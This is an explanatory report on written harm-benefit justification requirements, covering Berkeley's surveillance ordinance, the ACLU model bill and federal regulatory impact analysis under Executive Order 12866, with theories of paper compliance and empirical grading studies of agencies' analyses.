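# Harm-benefit justification before deployment: how agencies meet the requirement, and what that implies for capable AI

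## What a justification requirement asks for

A justification requirement bars an action until its sponsor has shown in writing that the benefits outweigh or justify the harms. The sponsor is the agency or company that wants to act, and it normally writes its own justification. Two established examples in the United States are local surveillance ordinances and federal regulatory review. A surveillance ordinance requires a police department or other local agency to publish a report on a surveillance technology, and usually to win a vote of elected officials, before buying or using it. Federal regulatory review took its present form in 1993, when President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to issue a regulation only after determining that its benefits justified its costs. Legislators have since begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence.

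A justification requirement has five parts. The trigger determines which actions need a justification. The document is what the sponsor has to write. The standard is the conclusion that somebody must reach before the action can go ahead, for example that benefits outweigh costs. The review body examines the justification, and may be a city council, a volunteer board or a central government office. The consequence of failure is what happens to a sponsor who files nothing, files something poor or goes ahead regardless. These parts vary independently. A law can require a long document but set no standard, or set a strict standard that nobody has the power to enforce.

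### A surveillance ordinance, step by step

Santa Clara County, California, passed the first ordinance of this type in 2016. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns for these laws, compared the first 18 and found a common sequence. The agency publishes a report and a draft use policy, then the public comments and the council votes. If the council approves, the agency reports every year on how it used the technology.

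Berkeley City Council's *Surveillance Technology Use and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018) covers electronic tools that collect information traceable to a person or group, such as licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and facial recognition software. The city manager needs the council's approval before seeking grant money for such a tool, acquiring it, using it in a new way, or agreeing with an outside body to share the tool or its data. Including grants makes sense because once a department has won the money, refusing the technology means giving up the money.

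The department writes two documents. The surveillance impact report, which Berkeley calls a Surveillance Acquisition Report, forecasts the tool's effects and argues for its use. It has eleven mandatory headings, including the tool's purpose, its likely effects on civil liberties and on particular communities, measures that could reduce those effects, the full cost with staff counted, the vendor's access to the data, the alternatives the department considered, and comparable governments' experience with the same technology. The use policy, which binds staff once the council approves it, sets out who may use the tool and for what, which uses are prohibited, how long the city keeps the data and why, and what sanctions follow a deliberate breach.

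A police oversight commission then has 30 days to recommend approval, object, propose changes or take no action. If it objects or takes no action, the proposal can still proceed. The council makes the decision at a public meeting.

The Berkeley Municipal Code (2018) allows the council to approve a proposal only after determining that it meets three conditions. The benefits to the community must outweigh the costs. The proposal must protect people's rights and liberties "to the maximum extent possible" while still allowing the technology to serve its purpose. The council must also judge that no feasible alternative has similar utility and less impact on those rights.

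This test is demanding on paper, but its wording leaves a sponsor some room. The council weighs the technology as "used according to its Surveillance Use Policy", so the finding assumes that staff will obey the policy. Safeguards are required only as far as the purpose allows, and the department chose the purpose. The comparison with alternatives depends on "similar utility", so a department that describes its need as live aerial video within two minutes has ruled out most alternatives to drones. The 2018 ordinance also does not prescribe a method of weighing or require the council to give written reasons.

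Each November the city manager reports on every approved technology, covering data sharing, complaints, audits, violations, breaches, effectiveness and cost. The council may then change the use policies. A resident who believes the city has broken the ordinance must give written notice and allow 90 days for the city to remedy the alleged violation before asking a court for an injunction. EFF objects to such clauses because they let an agency ignore the law until somebody threatens to sue.

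*An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), a model bill the American Civil Liberties Union offers to local legislators, follows the same sequence but differs from Berkeley's law on several points.

| | Berkeley | ACLU model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Ordinary notice of the council meeting | Both documents online for at least 21 days before the hearing |
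| Costs and benefits | Benefits must outweigh costs | Same |
| Civil liberties | Safeguards as far as the purpose allows | Proposal "will safeguard" them, with no qualification |
| Unequal effects | Report must assess them | Council must find no disparate impact on any community or group |
| Alternatives | No feasible, less harmful alternative of similar utility | No test, and no such heading in the report |
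| Yearly review | Council may change the use policy | Council must apply the approval standard again, and end or modify any use that fails it |
| Lawsuits | Injunction after notice and 90 days; legal fees up to $15,000 if the city acted arbitrarily | Any person may sue at once; a winning plaintiff recovers reasonable legal fees |

The model bill's bar on disparate impact is the strictest provision in either text. The bill defines such an impact as an adverse effect that falls disproportionately on people with legally protected characteristics. Read literally, it forbids a council to approve a camera network with that effect, however large the benefits, whereas Berkeley treats unequal effects as one factor to weigh among others. The model bill is weaker on alternatives, because a council applying it could approve a technology whose benefits exceeded its costs even if a less intrusive one would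 have done nearly as well.

### Regulatory impact analysis under Executive Order 12866

For federal regulations, the written justification is the regulatory impact analysis (RIA), an agency's study of the problem, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. *Executive Order 12866* (1993), still in force with amendments, requires the analysis, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews it. The harms differ in kind from those of surveillance. A regulation usually exists to protect people, and much of its cost is what businesses, governments and consumers spend or give up to comply.

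OIRA reviews only "significant" actions. An action can be significant because of its economic effects, or because it conflicts with another agency's work, alters grants or entitlements, or raises novel legal or policy issues. Every significant action needs some assessment of costs and benefits. A rule needs a full RIA if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially damage an interest such as a sector of the economy, public health or the environment.

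That trigger has changed recently. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) gave the threshold as $200 million, the figure President Joe Biden set in 2023, and described independent regulatory commissions as exempt. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) uses $100 million again. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) ended that exemption for independent agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, except for the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy.

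OIRA's acting administrator wrote *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) for agencies new to the system. Under the guide, an agency begins with the problem and its size. A typical problem is a market failure, such as pollution that harms people other than the polluter. The agency also asks whether an existing rule helped cause the problem. It then sets a baseline, its best prediction of what would happen without the new rule, and measures every cost and benefit as a change from that baseline. It does the same for alternatives, such as a looser or stricter version of the rule.

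Agencies give future sums less weight than present ones, and summarise their estimates at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The choice of rate matters a great deal for distant effects. A $100 benefit in 30 years is worth about $41 today at 3%, and about $13 at 7%. Agencies describe in words whatever they cannot measure. Rules with effects above $1 billion also need a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty.

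The order requires "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". Agencies must also choose the approach with the largest net benefits (benefits minus costs), unless a statute requires something else. Suppose a strict version of a rule yields benefits of $300 million at a cost of $200 million, and a milder version yields $250 million at a cost of $100 million. Benefits exceed costs in both, but the milder version has the larger net benefit, $150 million against $100 million. "Justify" is a looser word than Berkeley's "outweigh". Because some costs and benefits are hard to quantify, an agency can, under the order, adopt a rule whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits if it argues convincingly that the unmeasured benefits make up the difference.

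OIRA then has up to 90 days, with limited extensions, to review the draft, which it circulates to other agencies and White House offices. It may clear the rule with or without changes or return it for reconsideration, and the agency may withdraw it. According to Clark, OIRA can return a rule because the analysis is poor or does not support the rule, but also because the rule conflicts with the president's policies and priorities. A changed or returned rule is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the RIA persuaded anyone.

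If Berkeley's council never votes, the department cannot proceed, but under the 1993 order an agency may publish its rule if OIRA's review period ends without a return. Clark's guidance, however, tells agencies to wait until OIRA concludes its review. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, though regulations can still be challenged on other grounds. Disputes between OIRA and an agency go to the vice president or president.

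### Disclosing, analysing and justifying

Many laws resemble justification requirements but demand less. New York City's POST Act, which governs police surveillance technology, mainly requires disclosure. According to EFF, residents get 45 days to send comments to the police commissioner, but the city council cannot prohibit the technology. If the police published a report admitting that a tool did more harm than good, they would still have complied.

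A duty to analyse goes further, because the agency must answer a set question. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to study how certain rules affect small businesses and other small entities, and to describe what they have done to reduce the burden. The agency can still proceed if the answer is unfavourable. Under a duty to justify, it can proceed only if somebody concludes that the benefits are sufficient.

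Executive Order 12866 reads as a duty to justify, but it applies only as far as other law permits. Clark tells agencies to produce the analysis even where a statute forbids them to use it in the decision, because the public should see the likely consequences. In those cases, only the duty to analyse remains. The Congressional Research Service also describes the RIA as one input alongside statutory mandates and the administration's political priorities. Whether a law requires justification or only analysis affects how one should judge its results. It would be unfair to call a disclosure law a failure because no council ever refused anything under it, but an absence of refusals is more serious where the law makes approval conditional on a finding.

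### Three ways to satisfy a requirement

A sponsor can meet a justification requirement in substance, meet it only in form, or stay outside its scope. Meeting it in substance means gathering evidence that bears on the decision, comparing alternatives the sponsor might really adopt, and changing or dropping the plan if it compares badly. Meeting it only in form means filling in every section of the document after making the decision.

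The finished documents can look alike, and reviewers may disagree about which kind they are reading. In 2026 Berkeley's police proposed to combine licence plate readers, fixed cameras, private camera feeds and drones on one platform from Flock Safety. In the agenda packet of the Berkeley City Council (2026), the city's Police Accountability Board objects that the record held no criteria for choosing the vendor, that the board had too little time, and that nobody had assessed the four programmes as a single system. The police presentation did compare Flock with its competitors, in a few lines. The third objection is the most interesting, because a department could report fully on each programme without ever justifying the combination.

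Agencies can often legally stay outside the requirement's scope. Berkeley City Council's *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S* (2019), an amendment to the original law, keeps an exemption for municipal databases. The ACLU's bill exempts a database only if it holds no information from surveillance technology. Agencies can also bypass the requirement in emergencies. Berkeley's 2018 text lets the city manager use an unapproved tool when there is imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant property damage, with notice to the council within 30 days. EFF would remove property damage from such clauses, since police facing a large protest can always argue that property is at risk.

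The federal order also exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs or on an agency's internal organisation, and OIRA's administrator can exempt further categories. A rule with expected effects just under $100 million may avoid the full RIA. In October 2025, an OIRA memorandum on deregulatory actions encouraged agencies to use legal exemptions to bypass lengthy procedures, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation*.

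Some people want the requirement to cover fewer rules on principle. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) excerpts an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the analysis OIRA requires does not give useful guidance for such rules. They may be right about tax, but a researcher who studies only the documents that agencies file will miss every decision made without one.

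### Signs that review mattered

EFF warns that councils can become "mere rubber stamps". Rubber-stamping is approval that the review body would have given whatever the justification said, so it is hard to observe. A high approval rate is consistent with rubber-stamping, but also with sponsors expecting scrutiny and repairing or abandoning weak proposals before filing. Better evidence has to come from particular traces that review leaves behind.

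Refusal is the clearest of these, at least when the reviewers' reasons refer to the justification. Withdrawal can mean the same thing, since a sponsor may pull a proposal to avoid refusal, but sponsors also withdraw because of a smaller budget or a change of administration.

Amendments need more careful interpretation, because some are cosmetic and others change the substance of a proposal. Executive Order 12866 helps by requiring an agency, after publication, to identify the substantive changes since it submitted its draft to OIRA and which of them OIRA suggested. The ACLU's bill would have cities publish yearly counts of requests, approvals, rejections and requested modifications, which are useful but don't show how large the modifications were. Even a large change may have little to do with the documents. On 7 May 2026, after 156 people had spoken, the Berkeley City Council (2026) amended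 the drone and fixed-camera policies, sent reports back for more work, declined the full Flock contract and extended the existing plate-reader contract for 12 months. In the vote that amended the drone policy, it also asked the city manager for information to quantify the need for drones. Review clearly had an effect, but the request suggests that the written case had not settled whether the drones were needed.

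If writing justifications improves decisions, sponsors' predictions of cost and benefit should eventually become more accurate, and their errors should not all favor the proposal. Checking this requires records from after approval. Berkeley's annual reports must give yearly costs and information on effectiveness, so a reader can in principle compare them with the original acquisition report.

Compliance after approval matters because the council approved the technology assuming that staff would follow the use policy. Audits, complaints and deletion records show whether they do. The Berkeley police's draft policy called for keeping all drone footage for 60 days, and the mayor proposed five days for footage that is not evidence. The shorter limit protects people only if someone deletes the footage on time and someone else checks that it was deleted.

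## Why agencies may comply on paper: the theory

A department that proposes a new technology usually controls most of the evidence about it. Its staff have talked to the vendor, worked out the costs and perhaps run a trial, and the council learns much of what it knows from the department's report. Departments also have little reason to write long reports about tools they do not want. Someone else has often picked the product before the writer drafts the section on alternatives, and the writer's job is to get it approved.

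None of this requires dishonesty, since people who have spent a year on a project tend to believe in it. Federal agencies are in a similar position. Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, told a congressional committee in *Improving Regulatory Impact Analysis Through Process Reform* that there was often little evidence that agencies had used their analyses in making decisions. He had seen the problem under both parties and blamed institutions rather than individuals. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in a 2009 chapter that the Mercatus Center cites in its grading of regulatory impact analyses, called the analysis of one clean air rule "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis".

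An analysis written after the decision could still do some good if the sponsor had expected someone to read it critically, because a department that foresees a refusal may never propose the project.

### What an approval rate can hide

Officials learn what their political overseers will accept and stay within those limits, because going further puts their programmes and careers at risk. Political scientists call this the law of anticipated reactions. Mathew McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* (1999) uses the idea to explain how Congress can influence agencies that it seldom overrules.

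A small example shows how this affects approval rates. Suppose a city's departments could propose 100 projects, 40 of which are bad, with harms that exceed their benefits. A department gains 2 units if a bad project is approved, loses 3 if the council refuses it, and gets nothing if it never proposes it. The council approves every good project and has a 50% chance of catching a bad one. Proposing a bad project then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so departments withhold all 40, and the council approves all 60 projects it receives. If the council catches no bad projects, proposing one has a payoff of 2, so departments propose all 100 projects and the council approves them all.

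Both councils have a 100% approval rate, although one has stopped every bad project and the other has stopped none. The approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether a council is rubber-stamping.

More generally, if reviewers catch a share *q* of bad projects, proposing one is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 2 − 5*q*. This is negative when *q* is above 0.4. For any gain *G* and loss *L*, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

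| Share of bad projects caught | Value to sponsor of proposing one | Proposals filed | Approved | Approval rate | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 40 |
| 30% | +0.5 | 100 | 88 | 88% | 28 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 0 |

The council in the middle row has a review too weak to deter anybody, and 28 bad projects get through. Judged by refusals alone, it would look the toughest of the three because it turns down 12 projects.

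The result depends heavily on how much refusal harms the sponsor. If it does no harm, filing a bad project is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of approval. In that case, with reviewers who catch half of the bad projects, sponsors would file all 100, and the council would refuse 20 and approve 80, including 20 bad ones. The harm from refusal can include a lost grant, a bad headline or more suspicion next time. It doesn't include the work of writing the report, which the department does whether or not the project is approved. The harm can be small. Berkeley's police, for example, kept their existing plate readers when they lost the full Flock contract.

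A right to try again weakens deterrence too. Suppose a refused sponsor can resubmit once and suffers the loss of 3 only if it fails twice, and reviewers are no better at spotting bad projects the second time. A bad project then has a 75% chance of approval, and proposing it is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Real reviewers would probably remember the first attempt, though a council whose members changed after an election might not.

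Another assumption of the model is that sponsors know which of their projects are bad. Suppose they don't, and that a good project is also worth 2 to them. If reviewers catch half of the bad projects, filing an unexamined project is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 1, so a sponsor would file it. Identifying the bad projects first and dropping them raises the average to 1.2, so an honest analysis is worth at most 0.2 units per project to the sponsor. If it costs more than that, the sponsor is better off not knowing. The analysis would be worth 1.2 if reviewers caught every bad project, and nothing if they caught none. The fewer bad projects reviewers catch, the less reason sponsors have to do more than write the required justification.

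Reviewers also reject good projects by mistake. If they refused half of all proposals at random, good projects would be worth −0.5 as well, and sponsors would withhold those too. If the number of proposals falls after a law takes effect, we therefore can't tell whether the law deterred bad projects or good ones without finding out what the departments dropped.

Instead of simply filing or withholding a bad project, a sponsor can repair it, or leave it unchanged and improve the document. Suppose polished drafting cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 20%. Proposing the project is then worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, before the cost of the drafting. A full repair guarantees approval and a gain of 2, so the sponsor will prefer it only if the extra cost of repair over drafting is less than 1. Reviewers can make repair more attractive by gaining the expertise to detect bad projects despite polished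 drafting, or by obtaining information that the sponsor did not write.

### Procedures as a way of controlling agencies

Legislators may want a justification requirement for reasons that have little to do with good analysis. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), argue that politicians use procedures to stop agencies from drifting away from the bargain behind a law. Correcting an agency afterwards is hard. Suppose the House wants pollution rules set at 10 on a scale of strictness, the Senate wants 20 and the president wants 30, and they settle on 20. If the agency then issues a rule at 27, the president will prefer it to the original deal and veto any bill to restore 20. Even when all three dislike what the agency did, they have to bargain from a new starting point and will probably not return to the original deal.

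Constraining the agency before it acts is therefore safer, and procedures do this in two ways. They affect which information the agency has and whose evidence it must answer. They also force it to announce its plans early and move slowly, so that politicians can intervene before a decision is final. Politicians needn't watch the agency themselves, because the people the law was meant to help will complain. McCubbins and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz call this "fire-alarm" oversight, as opposed to "police-patrol" oversight, in which officials look for problems themselves.

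City surveillance laws fit this account fairly well. A city council has no second chamber, so in principle a simple majority can reverse a purchase, but a department that has signed a contract and trained its officers has created supporters who would fight a reversal. The 156 people who spoke at Berkeley's meeting were a fire alarm in the theory's sense. On this theory, even a poor report can succeed if it comes out early enough for opponents to organise.

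Procedures also favour particular groups, which political scientists call deck-stacking. McCubbins thinks the burden of proof may be the most important tool for this. US law requires a drug company to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, but under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that a chemical was hazardous. McCubbins reported in 1999 that, except for imminent dangers, the EPA had been unable to regulate any of the 50,000 chemicals potentially under its jurisdiction.

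A justification requirement puts the burden on whoever wants to act, so it favors inaction. Surveillance ordinances help residents who distrust the police. A cost-benefit requirement for regulations helps the businesses that would have to comply, and McCubbins expected that a 1990s Republican proposal to extend such analysis would reduce the number of regulations. People who support one of these laws and oppose the other may be basing their judgment on who they think should benefit rather than on the value of analysis.

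Direct tests have gone against parts of the theory. Balla, in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied the public comment process when Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, changed how it paid doctors. The agency responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to the reform's intended beneficiaries, whom deck-stacking implies it would favour. Woods, in the journal *Regulation and Governance*, surveyed administrators in US states. They thought elected officials had less influence over the content of rules where those rules had to go through regulatory analysis, especially a cost-benefit test. The survey measured perceptions, and states that require analysis may differ in other ways. Still, the finding is plausible, because a technical study gives an official a respectable reason to resist a politician. Neither result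 shows whether the rules became better or worse.

### Symbols of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman began by asking why American employers created equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although the law did not clearly define discrimination. *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work, draws on a 1992 article to list three conditions that leave organisations to work out for themselves what compliance means: the law is ambiguous, it regulates procedures, and its enforcement is weak.

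An employer sets up a grievance procedure, it survives a legal challenge or never faces one, and other employers copy it. Courts may then accept the procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply, whether or not it reduces discrimination. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations subject to a law help determine what it comes to require. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When Organizations Rule* that such structures had influenced how judges understood compliance with antidiscrimination law. Edelman (2016) developed the argument at book length in *Working Law*, which describes how managers and compliance professionals reinterpret legal duties before judges see them.

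Surveillance ordinances can meet all three conditions. Berkeley's ordinance, for example, has a loosely worded standard, mandatory headings that regulate procedure, and a waiting period before residents can sue. Edelman's theory therefore suggests that a completed template will come to count as a justification. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a privacy officer who sincerely believes in the template will defend it better than a cynical one would.

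*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied the theory to companies, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors, product demonstrations, and industry literature. Waldman concluded that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection and, as reported in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), added impact assessments to the list. Interviews are good evidence of how people handle such documents, but weaker evidence of how the same companies would have behaved without any privacy law, and calling the law a failure requires that comparison.

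A procedure adopted as a symbol can also become substantive. Talking About Organizations notes that courts sometimes hold employers liable even when they have a grievance procedure. Employers then have less to gain from an empty procedure. The staff hired to run the procedure may also start to take its purpose seriously.

### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, reached a similar conclusion about auditing in the 1990s, though his argument did not depend on the law being ambiguous. Auditors cannot watch everything a hospital or a police force does, so they audit the organisation's system for controlling itself, by checking that policies exist and that staff have signed the right forms. Organisations then arrange their work so that auditors can check it. Power called the result a ritual of verification, which reassures outsiders without necessarily showing whether the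 service is any good.

For surveillance technology, this would mean annual reports that could be accurate but list mostly training sessions and completed audits, and include little on whether the cameras helped solve crimes. A clearer statute wouldn't solve the problem, because a camera network's effect on crime would still be much harder to establish than the number of training sessions held.

Maltby begins *There is no such thing as audit society*, a critical reading of Power, by acknowledging that Power's terms spread far beyond accounting. The terms are less useful as a test, because a clean audit can be read as empty comfort and a damning one as a show of rigour. For evidence to count against the idea of ritual, we need a further condition. A reasonable one is whether organisations with good audit results perform better on something the auditor did not measure.

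### Whether impact statements make agencies think

The longest argument about paper compliance concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before major actions that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies must analyse these effects, but the act does not require them to justify the action. The hope was that agencies forced to study environmental harm early would begin to care about it. Miller, Anderson and Liroff (1976), in *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making*, wrote that Congress had sought to alter "the very personality of government", but that officials and litigants had used the statements mostly to fight over individual projects.

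Eugene Bardach and Lucian Pugliaresi argued in a 1977 article, *The Environmental-Impact Statement vs. the Real World*, that agencies wrote environmental impact statements defensively, with a future lawsuit in mind. A judge may send a statement back for leaving something out but is unlikely to do so for being tedious. Agencies therefore include every conceivable effect and avoid frank speculation that an opponent could quote in court. The statements become longer and less useful, and decision-makers get their advice elsewhere.

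Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, gave a more hopeful account. To write the statements, agencies had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists. These employees would have had little power against the engineers on their own, but outside groups could criticise a weak statement and courts could delay the project, so the engineers had reason to listen when a specialist warned of trouble. They could then find it easier to move a road or change a dam's design than to defend the original plan. In Taylor's account, agencies rethought their projects in these internal negotiations, well before the public saw a finished statement.

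*The National Environmental Policy Act: Retrospect and Prospect*, a 1976 article, conceded that the act could not mandate the policy it declared but held that the impact statement had changed how federal agencies made decisions. McCubbins goes further and credits NEPA with effectively halting the construction of new nuclear plants after a 1971 court decision applied it to the Atomic Energy Commission. That probably overstates the act's effect, since electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and reactor construction costs rose sharply.

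The two readings are more compatible than they look, because the same lawsuit that frightens one official into padding a statement gives a specialist in the same agency some bargaining power. An agency could easily write an unreadable document and still build a better road. Bardach and Pugliaresi have the stronger case about the documents, and Taylor explains more convincingly how a project might improve anyway. But Taylor's mechanism works only if specialists join the project while the design can still change and outsiders can create problems for the agency. A police department that asks an analyst to write up a finished purchase has involved the analyst too late, and in many cities it faces little risk of a lawsuit.

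### What each theory predicts

Applied to city departments and regulators, these accounts lead to different expectations. Some are extrapolations, since Edelman studied employers and Power studied auditing.

| Theory | Amendments | Withdrawals | Boilerplate | Evasion of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated refusal | Mostly before filing | Common before filing if refusal is costly | Useful only if it fools reviewers | Grows as review becomes stricter |
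| Political control | Follow complaints from organised groups | Follow early opposition | Harmless if the public still gets warning | Opponents notice and contest it |
| Symbolic compliance | Add policies, training and audits; leave the project alone | Rare | Common, copied from documents that survived challenge | Little need, because filing is cheap |
| Audit ritual | Change records and controls | Rare | Standard indicators that are easy to check | Hard-to-audit effects disappear from reports |
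| Defensive paperwork | Lengthen the document | Follow lawsuits and delay | Common and very long | Strong incentive to avoid a full statement |
| Internal change (Taylor) | Early changes to the design | Some, before publication | Declines as specialists gain influence | Specialists argue against it |

The timing of amendments distinguishes the theories better than the number of amendments does. If the important changes come before filing, few of them will appear in the public record, and a researcher will need internal drafts or interviews to find the rest. Changes that follow a crowded public meeting fit the theory of political control, especially if they address the loudest complaint and leave the written analysis unchanged.

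Boilerplate is harder to interpret, because two cities that buy the same camera face many of the same risks and have no need to describe them in different words. Copying is suspicious where the facts should differ, such as when a small town's report repeats a big city's account of its crime problem or of the neighbourhoods the cameras will cover.

Evasion may even be a sign that review has some effect. In the worked example, a sponsor facing strict reviewers gets nothing from a bad project that it withholds, but gets 2 if it can pass the project off as an exempt database or an emergency purchase. Under a council that approves everything, doing this only saves the sponsor from writing a report. If departments claim more exemptions soon after reviewers become stricter, they probably expect that some of their proposals would otherwise fail.

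## Graded reviews of regulatory impact analyses

Federal agencies publish their regulatory impact analyses and write them to a common set of instructions, so outsiders can score them. Researchers have used checklists, which record whether an analysis contains certain items, such as a dollar estimate of benefits, and graded scales, which record how well it covers each item. Both kinds of study take their criteria from Executive Order 12866 and from guidance by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that houses OIRA. An agency with a low score has therefore fallen short of the government's own standard.

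### Yes-or-no checklists

Hahn and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing regulatory impact analyses*, scored the analyses of 48 major health, safety and environmental rules from April 1996 to July 1999. One researcher filled in a scorecard for each rule from its analysis and the agency's official notice, a second checked the answers, and the two settled differences by discussion. Agencies had calculated net benefits for only 29% of the rules, although the order required them to show that benefits justified costs. They discussed no alternatives for 27% of the rules, and estimated the costs and benefits of alternatives for 31%.

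The scorers rarely disagreed, because most of the questions were easy. An agency got credit for discussing alternatives if it mentioned that other approaches existed. A harder item on the scorecard was whether the agency had considered the most important alternatives, but the researchers left it out of their published summary because the answers were too subjective. That was reasonable in a study meant to be repeatable, but it left the summary without the item most relevant to whether the agency had made a real choice.

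*How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (Hahn and Dudley, 2007) applies 79 such questions to 74 EPA analyses from 1982 to 1999. Every analysis had a dollar figure for some costs, but only about half had one for any benefits, and 69% did not report net benefits. Missing data can't explain all of these omissions, because 39 analyses had dollar figures for both costs and benefits, and in 16 of them the EPA never subtracted one from the other. In two analyses, the EPA estimated how many lives a rule would save but put no dollar value on them, although economists had extensively studied how to do so.

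The scores varied widely between analyses but showed no clear trend across the Reagan, Bush and Clinton presidencies. The EPA got worse on some items. For example, the share of its analyses that gave a dollar cost for any alternative fell from 78% under Reagan to 43% under Clinton. If agencies learned to write good analyses simply by writing many of them, 17 years should have been long enough to show some improvement.

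### Grading on a scale

Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center designed a more demanding test and first applied it in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*. The project, which became the Regulatory Report Card, ran until 2013. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) gives results for all 130 rules proposed by executive agencies in that period that required or prohibited something, were large enough to need a full analysis, and had cleared OIRA. They made up less than 1% of the 14,795 rules that agencies proposed.

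Two trained evaluators read the proposal and the analysis for each rule and scored every criterion from 0 to 5. On the scale in *Assessing the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* (Ellig and Morrall, 2010), a 0 means little or no relevant content, a 1 means a perfunctory statement, and a 2 means some relevant discussion with some documentation. A 3 means reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects, and a 4 means reasonably thorough analysis of most aspects. A 5 requires complete analysis of nearly all aspects, with at least one example of best practice.

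For the criterion on alternatives, for example, evaluators scored whether the agency named alternatives, how wide a range it considered, and how well it estimated their benefits, costs and net benefits, and then averaged the scores. An agency might describe its alternatives clearly (4) but consider only slightly stricter and looser versions of its own plan (2). It might estimate their costs well (4) but give their benefits one sentence (1) and never compare their net benefits (0). Its average would be 2.2, a little below the 2.7 that real rules scored. On the earlier checklist, the same agency would get a "yes" for discussing alternatives.

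Reviewers scored the quality of the analysis on four criteria, for a maximum of 20 points. The average score was 10.7 and the highest was 18. Agencies did worst at describing the problem they wanted to solve. For 48% of the rules, they offered no significant evidence of the problem's existence, size or cause. They outlined some alternatives reasonably well for 70% of the rules, but considered a wide range for only 19% and compared net benefits reasonably thoroughly for 30%. Only one rule came with a reasonably complete plan for checking its effects later.

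Evaluators also looked for an explanation of how the analysis had affected the agency's decisions. According to Ellig and Morrall, an agency could earn points even if it rejected the option with the largest net benefits, as long as it did so openly and for clear reasons. Even so, agencies gave a reasonably thorough explanation for only 22% of the rules, and Ellig counts 59% with no explanation. The 59% may be slightly too high, because his chart puts scores of 0 to 2 in that group, and a 2 normally means there was some relevant discussion.

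Ellig points out that most agencies did not claim to have used their analyses, even though exaggerating their use would please OIRA. He adds that agencies have a reason to keep quiet, because opponents can challenge an analysis in court if the agency relied on it. Some agencies may therefore have used their analyses without saying so.

### How often agencies monetise both sides

The most recent large checklist study is Cecot and Hahn (2020), *Transparency in Agency Cost–Benefit Analysis*. Between October 2015 and September 2018, executive agencies issued 167 rules large enough to need a full analysis, and monetised at least some costs and some benefits for 37 of them (22%). Cecot and Hahn scored only those 37, the most complete analyses of the period. In 17 of them (46%), the summary mentioned how the analysis related to the agency's decision. Those 17 cover about a tenth of the 167 rules,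 though some of the 130 that were not scored may also have had an explanation.

Official counts are similar. The White House (2025) listed 58 major rules from executive agencies for fiscal year 2023. Of these, 19 (33%) had dollar estimates of both benefits and costs, ten had estimates of costs alone, and one had estimates of benefits alone. For the previous three years, the White House (2024) reported dollar estimates of both benefits and costs for 31 of more than 200 rules, or about 15%.

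The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined another 57 rules from 2011 to 2013. Ellig and Williams summarise the results in *David Versus Godzilla*, and the table includes them with the others.

| Source | Rules or analyses | Money figures | Alternatives | Effect on decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues | 48 rules, 1996–1999 | 29% gave net benefits | 73% mentioned any; 31% estimated their costs and benefits | Not reported |
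| Hahn and Dudley | 74 EPA analyses, 1982–1999 | 53% had both; 31% gave net benefits | 81% considered any; 27% calculated their net benefits | Not reported |
| Ellig | 130 proposed rules, 2008–2013 | 63% had both | 30% compared net benefits reasonably thoroughly | 22% explained it reasonably thoroughly |
| GAO, in Ellig and Williams | 57 rules, 2011–2013 | 76% had benefits; 37% gave net benefits | 81% discussed any | Not reported |
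| Cecot and Hahn | 167 rules, 2015–2018 | 22% had both | Not reported | 46% of the 37 scored mentioned it |
| White House | 58 rules, fiscal year 2023 | 33% had both | Not reported | Not reported |

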